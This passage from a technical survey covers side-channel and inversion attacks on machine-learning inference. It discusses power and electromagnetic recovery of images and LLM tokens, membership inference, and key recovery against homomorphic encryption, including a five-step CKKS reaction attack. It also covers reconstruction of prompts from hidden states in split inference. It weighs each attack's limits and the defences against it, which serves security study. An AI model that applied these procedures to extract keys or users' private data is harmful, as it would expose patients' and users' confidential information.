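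In October 2026 Etim and colleagues produced the first full-size colour pictures from a power sensor on the chip itself. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim rent parts of the same FPGA. The attacker's part measures how far a signal travels along a chain of logic gates in a fixed time. Signals slow down when the voltage drops, so this measurement tracks the victim's power draw without a probe. If the victim's circuit handles red, green and blue at once, the attacker gets only a grey picture, and a neural network adds plausible colours. The colours of a mole, which matter to a doctor, would then come from the network's prior. If the circuit handles the three colours in turn, the attacker can recover them from the traces.

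The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The victim's circuit computed only one filter of the first layer, and the researchers amplified its power use, slowed it to 25 MHz and took about a million sensor readings per image. The reconstructed pictures also depend on the assumption that power rises with brightness, which Etim and colleagues call idealised. Power more closely follows the number of 1s in a pixel's binary value, which is the same for a nearly black pixel of brightness 1 and a mid-grey one of brightness 128. The researchers therefore also trained classifiers to identify the subject from images showing only each pixel's count of 1s, without recovering the picture. Cloud companies currently rent each FPGA to one customer at a time, so they do not yet offer the shared arrangement used in the experiment.

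### The class of an image from one trace

Liu and colleagues designed their attack, ScaAR, to infer an attribute of the input instead of reconstructing it. It uses one electromagnetic trace per image to predict which of ten classes the image belongs to. They recorded 10,000 to 13,000 traces for each set of images, trained and tuned a small convolutional network on 90% of them, and tested it on the rest. They did not know the victim network's weights or the design of the commercial accelerator that ran it on an FPGA.

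| Device | Victim network | Images | Victim's own accuracy | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | ResNet-18 | Small photographs | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA | LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | Larger photographs | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet-5 | Small photographs | 72.4% | 96.3% |

The last row is odd because LeNet-5 misclassifies more than a quarter of these photographs from the pixels, yet the attack classifies almost all of them correctly from the emissions. A trace could carry information that LeNet-5 fails to use, but it is surprising that a small network could learn to extract it from 9,000 examples. The attack could also be relying on a shortcut, such as a slow drift in the equipment while the device processed one class after another.

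For the FPGA, there is evidence against such a shortcut. When Liu and colleagues ran an untrained network on the digits, the attack failed, although drift would have helped it as much as it would with a trained network. The failure also suggests that the leak comes from how a trained network responds to an image, not from loading the image into memory. Two further tests pointed to the first convolution as the source.

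They also removed the equipment and set it up again between profiling and attack, and accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. Both sessions used the same board, so this did not test the attack on a second one.

Finally, they recorded the emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model. The length of the trace showed how many tokens the model had written, and a statistical test could distinguish "H" from "Sad", the first tokens of "Happiness" and "Sadness". Alhalawani and colleagues developed this preliminary result into a full attack.

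### Why a language model's last step leaks

Before a language model writes a token, its final layer produces a hidden state h, which summarises everything in the conversation so far. The model then computes

z = Wh

where W is a fixed table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z contains a score for each token. The model picks the next token according to these scores. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the model that Alhalawani and colleagues attacked, h has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so this step takes about 263 million multiplications.

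Each number in h exists for only one token, but it takes part in 128,256 multiplications, always with the same weights and in the same memory layout. The projection is easy to find in the trace because it follows the model's sixteen main layers, which are visible one after another. Its weights W are public, so an attacker who estimates h can calculate the scores and read off the token.

The traces are too long for a network to process directly. Alhalawani and colleagues tried networks of up to 1.16 billion weights on the raw samples, and none exceeded 7% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 2%. They then converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and signal strength shown as brightness. They shrank each spectrogram to 256 × 256 pixels and fed it to ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs.

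This raised the accuracy to 97.2%. The earlier training on photographs mattered as much as the spectrogram. In a pilot with 30 words, the pretrained network reached 98.3%, while the best network that started from random weights reached 23.9%. When the researchers hid parts of the spectrogram, accuracy fell sharply only if they covered frequencies below about 150 MHz in the middle of the time window, when the processor performs the multiplications.

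### Fifty words and the rest of the vocabulary

The 97.2% comes from a closed-world test with 50 words about health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". When the researchers gave the classifier medical words outside its list, it labeled each as one of the 50, often with high confidence. An attacker could get the word wrong but still correctly conclude that the conversation is about health.

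To get beyond a fixed list, they trained a second network to estimate all 2,048 numbers of h from the spectrogram, and multiplied the estimate by W to score the whole vocabulary. For words from the training list, the correct token ranked first among all 128,256 in 94.3% of traces. This needed more data than the classifier did:

| Training traces per word | Classifier, 50 words | Estimate of h, 128,256 tokens |
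|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The network was trained on the hidden states of only 50 words, so it could score well by learning 50 points and returning the nearest one. The 94.3% result therefore does not show that it can read arbitrary text.

The 25 words that Alhalawani and colleagues left out of training are a better test. At first, the correct token ranked in the top 100 for only 11.8% of these words' traces. Different words have similar hidden states (their average similarity is about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), and the network had mostly learned what they have in common. Alhalawani and colleagues subtracted the average state from the training targets, then changed the objective to reward ranking the correct token high across the whole vocabulary. The correct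 token then reached the top 100 in 67% of traces, with a median rank of 54, compared with about 64,000 for guessing.

Even so, the correct token was among the first five guesses in 0.0% of traces. The attacker recovers words related to the correct one instead of the word itself. In an intermediate version, traces of "clinic" produced "doctor" and "patient". Some of that may come from the network's training, which was mostly on health vocabulary and would bias it towards such words whatever the trace contained. Comparing the results with a fixed list of 100 common health words would show how much the trace adds.

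### The meaning of a prompt

The hidden state also contains information about the user's question. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a third network to reconstruct the prompt from a hidden state. They needed no probe to train it, because anyone can run the public model on a computer and save its hidden states. They collected 2.7 million pairs of prompts and states this way, then fed the trained network the states they had estimated from electromagnetic traces.

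Across 1,024 test prompts, the reconstructions averaged 0.82 in semantic similarity to the originals, and 88.7% contained the exact keyword. Errors included "influen" for "influenza" and "sleep" for "sadness".

These figures provide little evidence of how well the attack would work on real questions, because every test prompt was an instruction to say "hello" followed by one keyword. The answer repeated the keyword, so identifying it in the prompt achieved little more than identifying it in the answer. The rest of the prompt never changed, so a network that estimates h could learn it during training and reproduce it for every trace. The third network would then describe the instruction correctly without any evidence from the victim's device. A longer, free-form prompt, such as a patient's three-sentence description of a rash, would be much harder to reconstruct.

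The researchers also compared the model's true hidden states across 17 wordings of the instruction. States for the same word under different wordings had an average similarity of 0.82, against 0.71 for different words under the same wording. Both the word and the prompt affect the state, so prompt recovery is possible in principle, but these states were taken directly from the model, not from traces.

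### From the test bench to a patient's home

Several other conditions favoured the attacker. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz and modified the program to send an electrical signal when the projection began. They used this signal to cut every trace, including those in the test set, to the right 22.5 milliseconds. They don't assume that a real attacker has this signal, and suggest searching the recording for the projection's characteristic pattern instead, but their accuracy figures don't include errors from such a search.

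All the answers were two tokens long, and the keyword always came second. The researchers don't report testing a second Raspberry Pi, although their scenario has the attacker profile one device and attack another. They expect differences between recording sessions to be a problem and suggest profiling under more varied conditions. A case would also make the board harder to reach with a probe. Many devices run language models on a graphics processor, whose faster clock and parallel work would probably make the signal harder to read.

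A realistic attacker who knows the model, has a similar device and can hide a probe near the victim's device might pick out sensitive words from a short list, if the signal patterns learned on one device also hold on the other. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can transcribe an ordinary conversation this way.

### Whether a photograph was in the training data

An attacker may also try to determine whether a network was trained on a particular patient's photograph, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained its network only on melanoma patients, confirming that a photograph was used reveals the patient's diagnosis. These attacks usually rely on the network's output, because networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on their training examples.

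*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device's power consumption to infer whether its network was trained on a given photograph, without seeing any output. The attacker has the photograph, knows its correct label, and can feed it to the device while measuring the power. Beforehand, the attacker trains four networks of the same design on similar images, runs them on the same type of chip, and records power traces for images they did and didn't train on. The attacker then trains a set of 500 decision trees to tell the two kinds of trace apart. The strongest signal appeared at the end of the computation, when the chip picks the class with the highest score.

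The study measures success by the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set. Guessing would score 0.5. The attack's best score was 0.907, close to the 0.945 achieved by an attack that sees the network's full output. When set to wrongly flag at most 1% of the images from outside the training set, the attack found 20% of the training images.

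But the network in that test had memorised its data. It was right about 93.9% of its training images and only 19.0% of new ones, and no hospital would use it. For a digit classifier that was right about 92% of new images, the attack scored 0.62 and found only 1.4% of the training images at the same threshold. More training data weakened the attack further:

| Training images | Gap between accuracy on training and new images | Attack score on a 32-bit chip |
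|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29.6 points | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 points | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 5.1 points | 0.57 |

Much of the signal came from whether the network had classified the image correctly. When Sanjaya and Mishra kept only correctly classified images, the score fell from 0.907 to 0.685. A well-trained network on a clinic's camera would probably leak little about who was in its training set, and the best protection is the standard practice of avoiding overfitting.

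### Masking, shuffling and their cost

Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shielding the device, randomising the order of its multiplications and masking the hidden state, but they tested none of these.

Masking suits the projection well because the device can pick random numbers r, compute Wr and W(h − r) separately, and add the results to get Wh. Neither calculation alone depends on h. This takes twice as many multiplications, about 525 million for each token. Other steps are harder to mask. ReLU, for example, turns −1 into 0, but if the device splits −1 into 3 and −4, applying ReLU to each part gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 0. The device therefore needs a more elaborate procedure for every such step, and another to find the highest score without revealing the scores. As with encryption keys, masking protects a network only if the measurements are noisy.

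Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue in *No TPU Left Behind* that effective masking of neural networks needs custom circuits. Shuffling the order of multiplications relies on a chip performing them one after another, but graphics processors and TPUs perform many at once. Their defence works on an unmodified Google Edge TPU. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy, and pick versions at random for each input. On most of the network, this brought the results of a standard leakage test below the detection threshold and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. The defence adds noise but leaves the average signal unchanged, so an attacker who wants the weights can average out the noise by recording more traces. A photograph processed only once might be safer than the weights,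 but the defence was designed to protect weights.

For FPGAs, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, found that the layout of the circuit affects how much it reveals about the input's class. They varied folding, which reuses a smaller circuit over more clock cycles instead of doing more of the work in parallel:

| Folding | Attack's accuracy (guessing: 10%) | Images per second |
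|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

The defence that halved the attack's accuracy also made the device thirteen times slower, and the attack still did much better than guessing. The skin camera could probably tolerate the slowdown, since it handles one patient at a time. The researchers also trained attack networks on each of four circuit designs for the same model and tested them on the other three. Accuracy fell to about 10–15%, so an attacker who profiles the wrong design learns almost nothing.

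Etim and colleagues tried to hide inputs by replacing each pixel value with a similar one that has a different number of 1s in binary. This reduced the accuracy of the victim's network more than the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on altered images regained much of the lost accuracy.

Approximate computing could protect a network with less computation than other defences, because it skips work instead of adding it. MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this approach to protect a network's weights. It divides the input's pixels into important and unimportant ones, and randomly skips about half of the unimportant ones in the first layer. The remaining multiplications happen at unpredictable times, so the attacker's traces no longer line up. The 2021 survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* reported no known attack on a protected network,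 but in January 2026 *Double Strike*, by Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, described an attack that broke MACPruning.

However, the program has to check whether each pixel is important, and it takes a different path depending on the answer. Casalino and colleagues could therefore see which parts of the trace held the multiplications for important pixels. They cut out those parts, joined them in order and ran an ordinary correlation attack on the result. With fewer than 50,000 traces, the attack recovered 24 of the 25 important weights they targeted, compared with 3 of 25 without the cutting and joining. The network had only 32 pixels and five neurons in its first layer, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights when attacking each one.

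They argue that removing the visible check wouldn't fix the defence, because the device still processes every important pixel every time. The same weakness would probably expose a photograph, since the pixels the device never skips are the ones that matter most for the diagnosis.

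## Side channels when the server computes on encrypted data

The attacks on enclaves and edge devices work because the hardware has to decrypt data before computing on it. Two techniques remove the decryption step from the server. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, the user splits the data among several servers so that no single one learns anything about it. In both cases the user's device still handles plaintext.

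### Adding and multiplying without the key

According to *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026), cryptographers envisioned homomorphic encryption in 1978, and in 2009 Gentry constructed the first scheme that allows arbitrary computation. Modern schemes hide each message behind a random-looking number and a small deliberate error.

Here is a toy version. The secret key is s = 7, and all results are remainders after division by 1,000. To encrypt the number 2, the phone scales it up to 200, picks a random a = 37 and an error of 3, and calculates

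b = 37 × 7 + 200 + 3 = 462

The ciphertext is the pair (37, 462). To decrypt it, the phone subtracts 37 × 7 from 462 and gets 203, or 2.03 after scaling down. Suppose the phone also encrypts 3 as (81, 865), with an error of −2. The server adds the two pairs without the key and gets (118, 327), because 1,327 leaves a remainder of 327 when divided by 1,000. The phone decrypts this to 501, or 5.01, which is close to the sum of 2 and 3.

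Multiplication uses the identity

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The server doesn't know s, but it can calculate the coefficients of 1, s and s². It then uses a special public key to turn this three-part ciphertext back into a pair. Errors grow with each multiplication, so a ciphertext can go through only a fixed number of successive multiplications unless the server refreshes it, a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping. Real schemes replace each number with a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, and one ciphertext can hold thousands of values in separate slots.

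The server can add, multiply and move values between slots, but it can't compare two numbers and act on the answer. *mmFHE* (Ahmed, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works around this limit in a radar system that measures heart rate and breathing or recognizes hand gestures. Ordinary radar software finds a person by picking the distance with the strongest echo. The mmFHE cloud server instead averages all the distances, weighting each by a power of its energy. If the energies at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 10, squaring gives weights of 1, 4 and 100, and the average position is 204/105, or about 1.94. The system's neural network squares its numbers where most networks would apply ReLU.

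### Splitting the input between servers

Suppose a pixel of the patient's photograph has brightness 200. The phone picks a random number between 0 and 255, say 231, and sends it to one server. It sends the other server 225, because 231 + 225 leaves a remainder of 200 after division by 256. Each share alone is a uniformly random number. Masking splits secrets in the same way, but keeps both shares on one chip.

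The servers can add secret values or multiply them by public weights without communicating, since each works on its own shares. To multiply two secret values x and y, they need random numbers u and v that neither server knows, and the product w = uv, all prepared and shared in advance. They exchange just enough to learn d = x − u and f = y − v. Then

xy = w + dv + fu + df

and each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side. Publishing d is safe because u is random and the servers use it only once. Comparisons, which ReLU needs, take several such exchanges.

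The protection depends on the servers not pooling their shares. If the hospital rents both servers from the same cloud company, the company can read both shares and add them up.

### The attacks that disappear

With homomorphic encryption, an operator who times the server, watches its memory or measures its power draw learns only about ciphertexts, which the operator already has. Since a secure ciphertext reveals only the message's length, the traces the server produces while processing it can't reveal more either.

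Ahmed and colleagues proved a related property for mmFHE, that any two inputs of the same size lead to the same sequence of operations and memory addresses. They assumed, without checking, that the encryption libraries behave correctly. A timing flaw in a library would matter little for the patient's privacy on the server, where the delays would depend on random-looking ciphertexts, but it could be serious on the patient's phone.

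In multi-party computation, each server's traces depend on its own shares and on messages that look random. An attacker who could measure every server might combine the traces, much as second-order attacks combine the leaks from two shares on a masked chip.

| Attack from earlier sections | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|
| Watching enclave memory change | No longer useful | No longer useful against one server |
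| Reading words from the tokenizer's memory addresses | Stopped, if the phone tokenizes the text | Stopped, if the phone tokenizes the text |
| Timing early exits | Stopped, if every input runs the whole network | Stopped, if every input runs the whole network |
| Reading the length of each streamed token | Stopped, because ciphertexts have a fixed size | Stopped, if all shares have a fixed size |
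| Counting the tokens in a question or answer | Still possible without padding | Still possible without padding |
| Holding a probe near the user's device | Still possible | Still possible |

Neither technique automatically protects the model's weights. If the server stores them unencrypted, its emissions or memory may still reveal them.

### One power trace of the user's device

The deliberate errors that protect a ciphertext are themselves secrets. In the BFV scheme, a homomorphic cipher for whole numbers, the device encrypts a message m as

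c₀ = Δm + p₀u + e₁

c₁ = p₁u + e₂

where p₀ and p₁ form the public key, Δ is a scaling factor, u is random, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors. An attacker who learns both errors can solve the second equation for u and then the first for m, without the secret key.

In 2022 Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues published *RevEAL*, which they describe as the first side-channel attack on homomorphic encryption. It targets the code that draws the random errors used in encryption in Microsoft's SEAL library before version 3.6. Each error polynomial has at least 1,024 coefficients, and the device draws new ones for every encryption, so the attacker has only one trace from which to recover them.

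SEAL ran different instructions for positive, negative and zero errors, which let the researchers identify the sign every time. To find the size of each error, they used templates rather than neural networks. The templates correctly identified −1 in 95.7% of cases but +1 in only 31.8%, most often confusing it with 2, 4 and 8. All four numbers have a single 1 in binary, so processing them draws similar amounts of power. Negative errors leaked more because SEAL also reversed their sign, which gave the researchers a second value to measure.

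The researchers estimate that the signs alone cut the work of recovering the message from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁴, which is still impractical. Adding the sizes cuts it to about 2⁴·⁴, or 21 steps. This estimate may be too optimistic because it relies on the templates' own probabilities. In the published examples, the templates assigned almost 100% probability to errors of 1 and 2, but across all tests they got these values right less than a third of the time.

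The attackers profiled and attacked the same device, a simple processor running at 1.5 MHz. A phone's processor runs more than a thousand times faster and would be much harder to measure. Microsoft replaced the vulnerable code in version 3.6, but Aydin and colleagues left open whether the new code leaks in another way. They advise against relying on masking, which is known to be vulnerable to single-trace attacks, and suggest shuffling the order of operations.

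A later attack on the secret key used neural networks. In *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks*, Aydin and Aysu targeted key generation in SEAL version 4.1. Every coefficient of the key is −1, 0 or 1, and the library transforms the coefficients into a form that makes multiplication faster. Aydin and Aysu trained convolutional networks to read the coefficients from a single power trace of this transformation.

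Aydin and Aysu's first attack read the secret key's coefficients from additions and subtractions with 98.3% accuracy. Compiler optimization removed that leak, but loading the coefficients from memory then leaked them instead. One network read half the coefficients with 98.8% accuracy, and another read the other half with 99.8%. Aydin and Aysu add the two error rates and report 98.6% as a worst case. At the separate rates, about 29 of the 4,096 coefficients would be wrong. An attacker could probably find and correct them with the public key, but Aydin and Aysu report only the accuracy for coefficients, not a complete recovered key.

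This attack is more damaging than RevEAL because the recovered key decrypts every photograph and result encrypted under it. But the attacker must be measuring when the device creates the key, which may happen only once. Aydin and Aysu ran only the transformation code, on a 12 MHz chip. They conclude that random delays don't stop the attack, since a neural network can locate the operations, but they give no accuracy figure for the delayed code.

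Timing attacks are less developed. Aydin and Aysu cite an earlier timing analysis of similar code that succeeded only 9% of the time and wouldn't work on SEAL, whose version of the operation runs in constant time.

Some systems use a hybrid design to shorten uploads. The phone encrypts its data with a small conventional cipher, and the server converts the result to homomorphic ciphertexts without decrypting it. Side-channel attacks can then target the phone's cipher. In *Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Resistance to Side-Channel Attacks*, Pace, Pelletier and Vaudenay (2026) used correlation power analysis on 35,000 traces to recover the 2,048-bit key of one such cipher, Elisabeth-b4.

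### Results that contain the key

CKKS, the scheme mmFHE uses, is popular for machine learning because it handles fractions and tolerates small errors. In the toy example, CKKS returns 2.03, while an exact scheme would round off the error and return 2.

In 2021 Li and Micciancio showed that anyone else who sees the unrounded answer can use it to recover the key. An observer who has the ciphertext (37, 462) and the decrypted 203 can subtract to get 259, then divide by 37 to get the key, 7. With a rounded answer of 200, the subtraction gives 262, and dividing by 37 in arithmetic modulo 1,000 gives 926 instead of the key. The attack on real CKKS works the same way, with polynomials in place of single numbers. It uses ordinary algebra and needs no learned model or probe.

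The server normally sees only the ciphertext, because the user decrypts the result. But *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* notes that in some applications the server can also obtain decrypted results through repeated interaction with the client. For example, the medical app might save each risk score to a patient record that the same cloud company hosts.

The usual defence, noise flooding, adds fresh random noise to the result before anyone else sees it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that OpenFHE, a widely used open-source library, supports it. The paper's own demonstrations leave it off, and the paper claims no protection against this kind of attack, so a library's support for noise flooding doesn't mean that applications use it. Later studies got around the defence where developers had set the noise for one computation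 and then ran another.

### A key from rejected answers

In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (October 2026) recovered CKKS keys without seeing any decrypted numbers. The attacker is a server that doesn't follow the protocol and learns only whether the client accepts each answer. For example, a medical app might reveal a rejection by asking again when a returned score isn't between −1 and 1.

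1. The server takes the public key, a pair (a, b) with b = as + e, and replaces a with a − Δ. Decrypting the new pair gives b − (a − Δ)s = Δs + e. The server now holds an encryption of the secret key.
2. Using public rotation keys, it moves the key's coefficients into separate slots. It still can't read them.
3. It multiplies one slot by 4 and all the others by 0, adds a fresh encryption of zero so that no two messages look related, and sends the result to the client.
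4. If that coefficient is 0, every slot decrypts to nearly 0 and the client accepts. If it is 1 or −1, the slot holds 4 or −4 and the client rejects the answer.
5. For each nonzero coefficient, the server repeats the step after subtracting 4 from the slot. A coefficient of 1 then gives 0, which the client accepts, and −1 gives −8, which it rejects.

If few coefficients are nonzero, the server can test many slots at once and halve the group whenever the client rejects it. The server then calculates the signs from the public key.

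| Coefficients in the key | Nonzero coefficients | Answers sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | About two thirds | 6,832 | 30 seconds |
| 16,384 | About two thirds | 27,313 | 8.4 minutes |
| 65,536 | About two thirds | 109,232 | 142 minutes |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1,801 | About 25 minutes for the signs |

Every run recovered the whole key. The times come from a simulated client that answers immediately. A patient who uploads a photograph twice a year will never give the server enough answers, but an automatic monitor might. mmFHE's keys have 32,768 coefficients, and its device sends a window of heart data every ten seconds. A monitor like this would process the roughly 54,600 answers needed for an ordinary key in just over six days, if it met the attack's conditions. The attack requires the client to decrypt whatever the server sends, check the result, and let the outcome affect something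 the server can see. The client must also publish rotation keys that allow the attack's second step, which not every application does.

Noise flooding doesn't help, because the signal is 4 and the limit is 1. Noise large enough to hide the signal would also make the client reject honest answers. Bian and colleagues recommend that the client respond in the same way whether or not the check succeeds. Otherwise, it can limit rejections per key and watch for unusual rejection rates. About 60% of the answers in the ordinary attack would fail the check, which should be easy to notice.

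Earlier reaction attacks recovered keys from other homomorphic schemes. None of these attacks violates the cipher's security definition, because in the security game nobody decrypts a ciphertext that the adversary constructed.

### Decisions that a protocol opens

A fixed computation does as much work on an easy photograph as on a hard one. To save time, designers can let the protocol reveal whether to stop early. In multi-party computation, the servers can jointly test whether the network is confident enough to stop and reveal only the yes-or-no answer. With homomorphic encryption, the phone can decrypt the intermediate prediction and tell the server whether to continue. Either way, the servers learn the exit decision directly, and it reveals as much about the photograph as the missing messages did in Kannan and colleagues' experiments with early exits.

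Pruning, which drops unimportant tokens partway through a language model, can reveal more. Suppose a question has 32 tokens and the protocol keeps eight. If it reveals their positions, the servers see one of about 10.5 million patterns, or up to 23 bits of information about the question. If it varies how many tokens it keeps and reveals only that number, they learn at most about five bits. If it always keeps eight and hides which ones, they learn nothing new, but they have to select and move the tokens without knowing where they are, which uses up some of the time that pruning saves.

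A protocol can also compute both branches and choose between them under encryption, but this eliminates the saving. Ahmed and colleagues point out a subtler problem with branches in CKKS. Different computations can leave different amounts of noise, so the noise in a decrypted result may reveal which branch produced it. They avoid this by running the same computation for every input.

### What mmFHE's cloud server can see

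mmFHE has an unusually clear statement of what its server learns. A patient's raw radar signal contains much more than a heart rate. In unencrypted recordings of hand gestures, a random forest identified which of 12 people was moving with 99.9% accuracy within a session. Encryption hides this from the server, which never receives a distance, a heart rate or a waveform. Ahmed and colleagues list what it does learn:

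- The number and size of the ciphertexts. A ten-second window takes four ciphertexts of 5.5 megabytes each, whoever is in the room.
- The settings of the system, such as the number of antennas, and the neural network's design and weights, which the researchers treat as public.
- The device's network identity, and when and how often it runs.

Session timing can matter in a patient's home. If the radar starts whenever someone gets into bed, the session times show when the patient sleeps. Running it around the clock would hide this but produce many more encrypted windows.

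The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues trust the radar device, so their analysis doesn't cover a probe held beside it. They also trust the server to run the agreed computation. A dishonest server could run a different one, such as a test for an illness, and return the result for the device to decrypt without anyone noticing. Ahmed and colleagues rule out Li and Micciancio's attack because the server never receives a decrypted result, but this stops being true if the hospital uploads the heart rates to the same cloud company. If the device passes on the full heartbeat waveform instead of a rate, it may expose the same signal that identifies the patient.

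### The cost of private inference

Ahmed and colleagues measured mmFHE on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti graphics card, with a Raspberry Pi 4 as the user's device:

| | Vital signs (10 seconds of radar) | Gesture (3 seconds of radar) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing without encryption | 2.79 milliseconds | 13.55 milliseconds |
| Processing with encryption | 1.21 seconds | 5.76 seconds |
| Slowdown | 434 times | 425 times |
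| Upload for each window | 22 megabytes | 156 megabytes |
| Encryption on the Raspberry Pi | 0.84 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Keys, uploaded once | 1.4 gigabytes | 2.7 gigabytes |

The vital-signs system runs in real time, but the gesture system doesn't, because both the device and the server need almost twice as long as the gesture itself. Its upload would also require more than 400 megabits per second. These figures already include the gain from packing many radar frames into each ciphertext. Without packing, the vital-signs calculation took 99 seconds.

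Encryption slows the gesture system's neural network far more than it slows the system as a whole. Without encryption, most of the running time goes to signal processing, and the network's three small layers take only about a quarter of a millisecond. Under encryption, those layers take 4.46 seconds, about 18,000 times as long.

Encryption itself barely affected accuracy, which was 84.5% with it and 84.7% without it. But a conventional system that processed the radar signal in plaintext and used a richer network reached 95.0%. Most of the loss came from simplifying the computation until it needed only 11 multiplications in a row and no bootstrapping.

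Large language models have far more layers. If the medical app normally writes 50 tokens per second, then with a slowdown of 425 times, each token would take 8.5 seconds and a 400-token answer would take almost an hour. At 18,000 times, the answer would take 40 hours. These figures are only illustrations, since the slowdown depends on the model and the hardware.

Multi-party computation avoids much of the heavy arithmetic but makes the servers wait for each other. Suppose a network has 50 activation layers, each needing ten rounds of messages, and a round trip between the two companies takes 20 milliseconds. The servers then spend ten seconds waiting, however fast their processors are. Putting them in the same building cuts the delay but also makes it easier for one person to gain access to both.

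By comparison, Asad and Grunseid found that well-tuned software runs almost as fast in a GPU enclave as outside one, and TLS adds almost no overhead to running a model. Most services that run large models for the public therefore use plain TLS, and those that want to hide data from the operator usually choose enclaves. Homomorphic encryption is more realistic for the clinic's skin camera, which might send a small classifier one photograph every few minutes and could wait for the answer.

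## What the receiving server can reconstruct after decryption

Homomorphic encryption is slow because the server has to compute on data without decrypting it. Split inference avoids this slowdown by letting the server decrypt the features that the patient's phone sends. Recovering the photograph or question from these features is not a side-channel attack, because the server is their intended recipient and the encryption protects them only in transit. How much the server can recover depends on the features themselves.

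### Two methods of feature inversion

Call the phone's layers F, the photograph x and the features h = F(x). An attacker who knows F can start from a random picture and keep adjusting it until its features match the ones that arrived:

x* = the x that minimises d(F(x), h) + λR(x)

Here d measures the difference between two sets of features, R penalizes pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If one detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, pixels of brightness 200 and 180 give a feature of 20, but so do 120 and 100. The attacker then has to rely on R, a crude prior, to choose between them. If another detector adds the two pixels and gives 380, only 200 and 180 fit both features.

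The other method is to train a decoder. The attacker runs many public photographs through F, records the features, and trains the decoder to turn them back into photographs. Training takes a while, but each later reconstruction takes a single pass through the decoder.

He, Zhang and Lee published early versions of both methods in 2019. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, compared them with a new attack called progressive feature optimisation. It searches only among pictures that a face generator can draw, adjusting the generator's early blocks, which control the overall face, before its later ones, which control detail. The target was an image classifier, ResNet-18, split at three depths. The photographs were 64 pixels wide, and the generator had never seen the people in them. The scores are in decibels, and 20 decibels more means an error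 one-tenth the size:

| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, 2019 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained decoder, 2019 | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| Progressive feature optimisation, 2025 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, 33.1 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 6, and 21.8 decibels to about 21. The new attack made early splits much more dangerous, but at the late split it beat the 2019 decoder by only one decibel. The new attack also depends on knowing F. When the attacker could only submit pictures and observe the features, the early-split score fell from 33.1 to 19.3 decibels.

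*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes FIA-Flow, an attack that requires much less knowledge. The attacker never sees the model layers that run on the phone. The attack trains on at most 4,096 photographs and their features, and a server operator could collect these pairs by installing the app. One network converts the features into the compressed form that an image generator works with, and a second, adapted from Stable Diffusion, corrects the result in one step.

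One attack targeted ResNet-50, which processes a picture in four stages, and a classifier then labeled the reconstructions. It was right for 71.3% of them when the split between phone and server came in the first stage, 71.0% in the second, 69.8% in the third and 36.8% in the fourth. Versions of this classifier typically label 76% to 81% of original photographs correctly, so three stages of processing on the phone hid very little about the subject.

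At the fourth stage, the classifier was right about only 4.4% of the reconstructions made without the generator's correction step, yet their pixel error was practically the same as with it. The correction therefore made the images recognisable without bringing them closer to the originals. A mole reconstructed from this stage might be the right kind of mole with an invented border.

### Prompts from hidden states

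A language model's features are easier to invert. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proved that, under conditions ordinary models meet, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states. It also gave a method for recovering the exact prompt from them without any training.

The method works because each position's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position. An attacker who knows the phone's layers can try every token in the first position, keep the one whose state matches, and then do the same for each later position in turn. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token question takes at most 2.56 million attempts, whereas trying whole questions would take about 10¹⁰². The actual algorithm uses gradients to try likely tokens first.

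Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, recover a prompt's tokens simultaneously. They adjust a list of numbers for each position until the resulting hidden states match those the server received, then pick the token whose entry in the model's embedding table is closest. They tested the attack on patients' questions to doctors, using ten models with the first five blocks of layers on the user's device. It recovered between 92% and 99.9% of the tokens. For an eight-billion-parameter model, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one graphics card.

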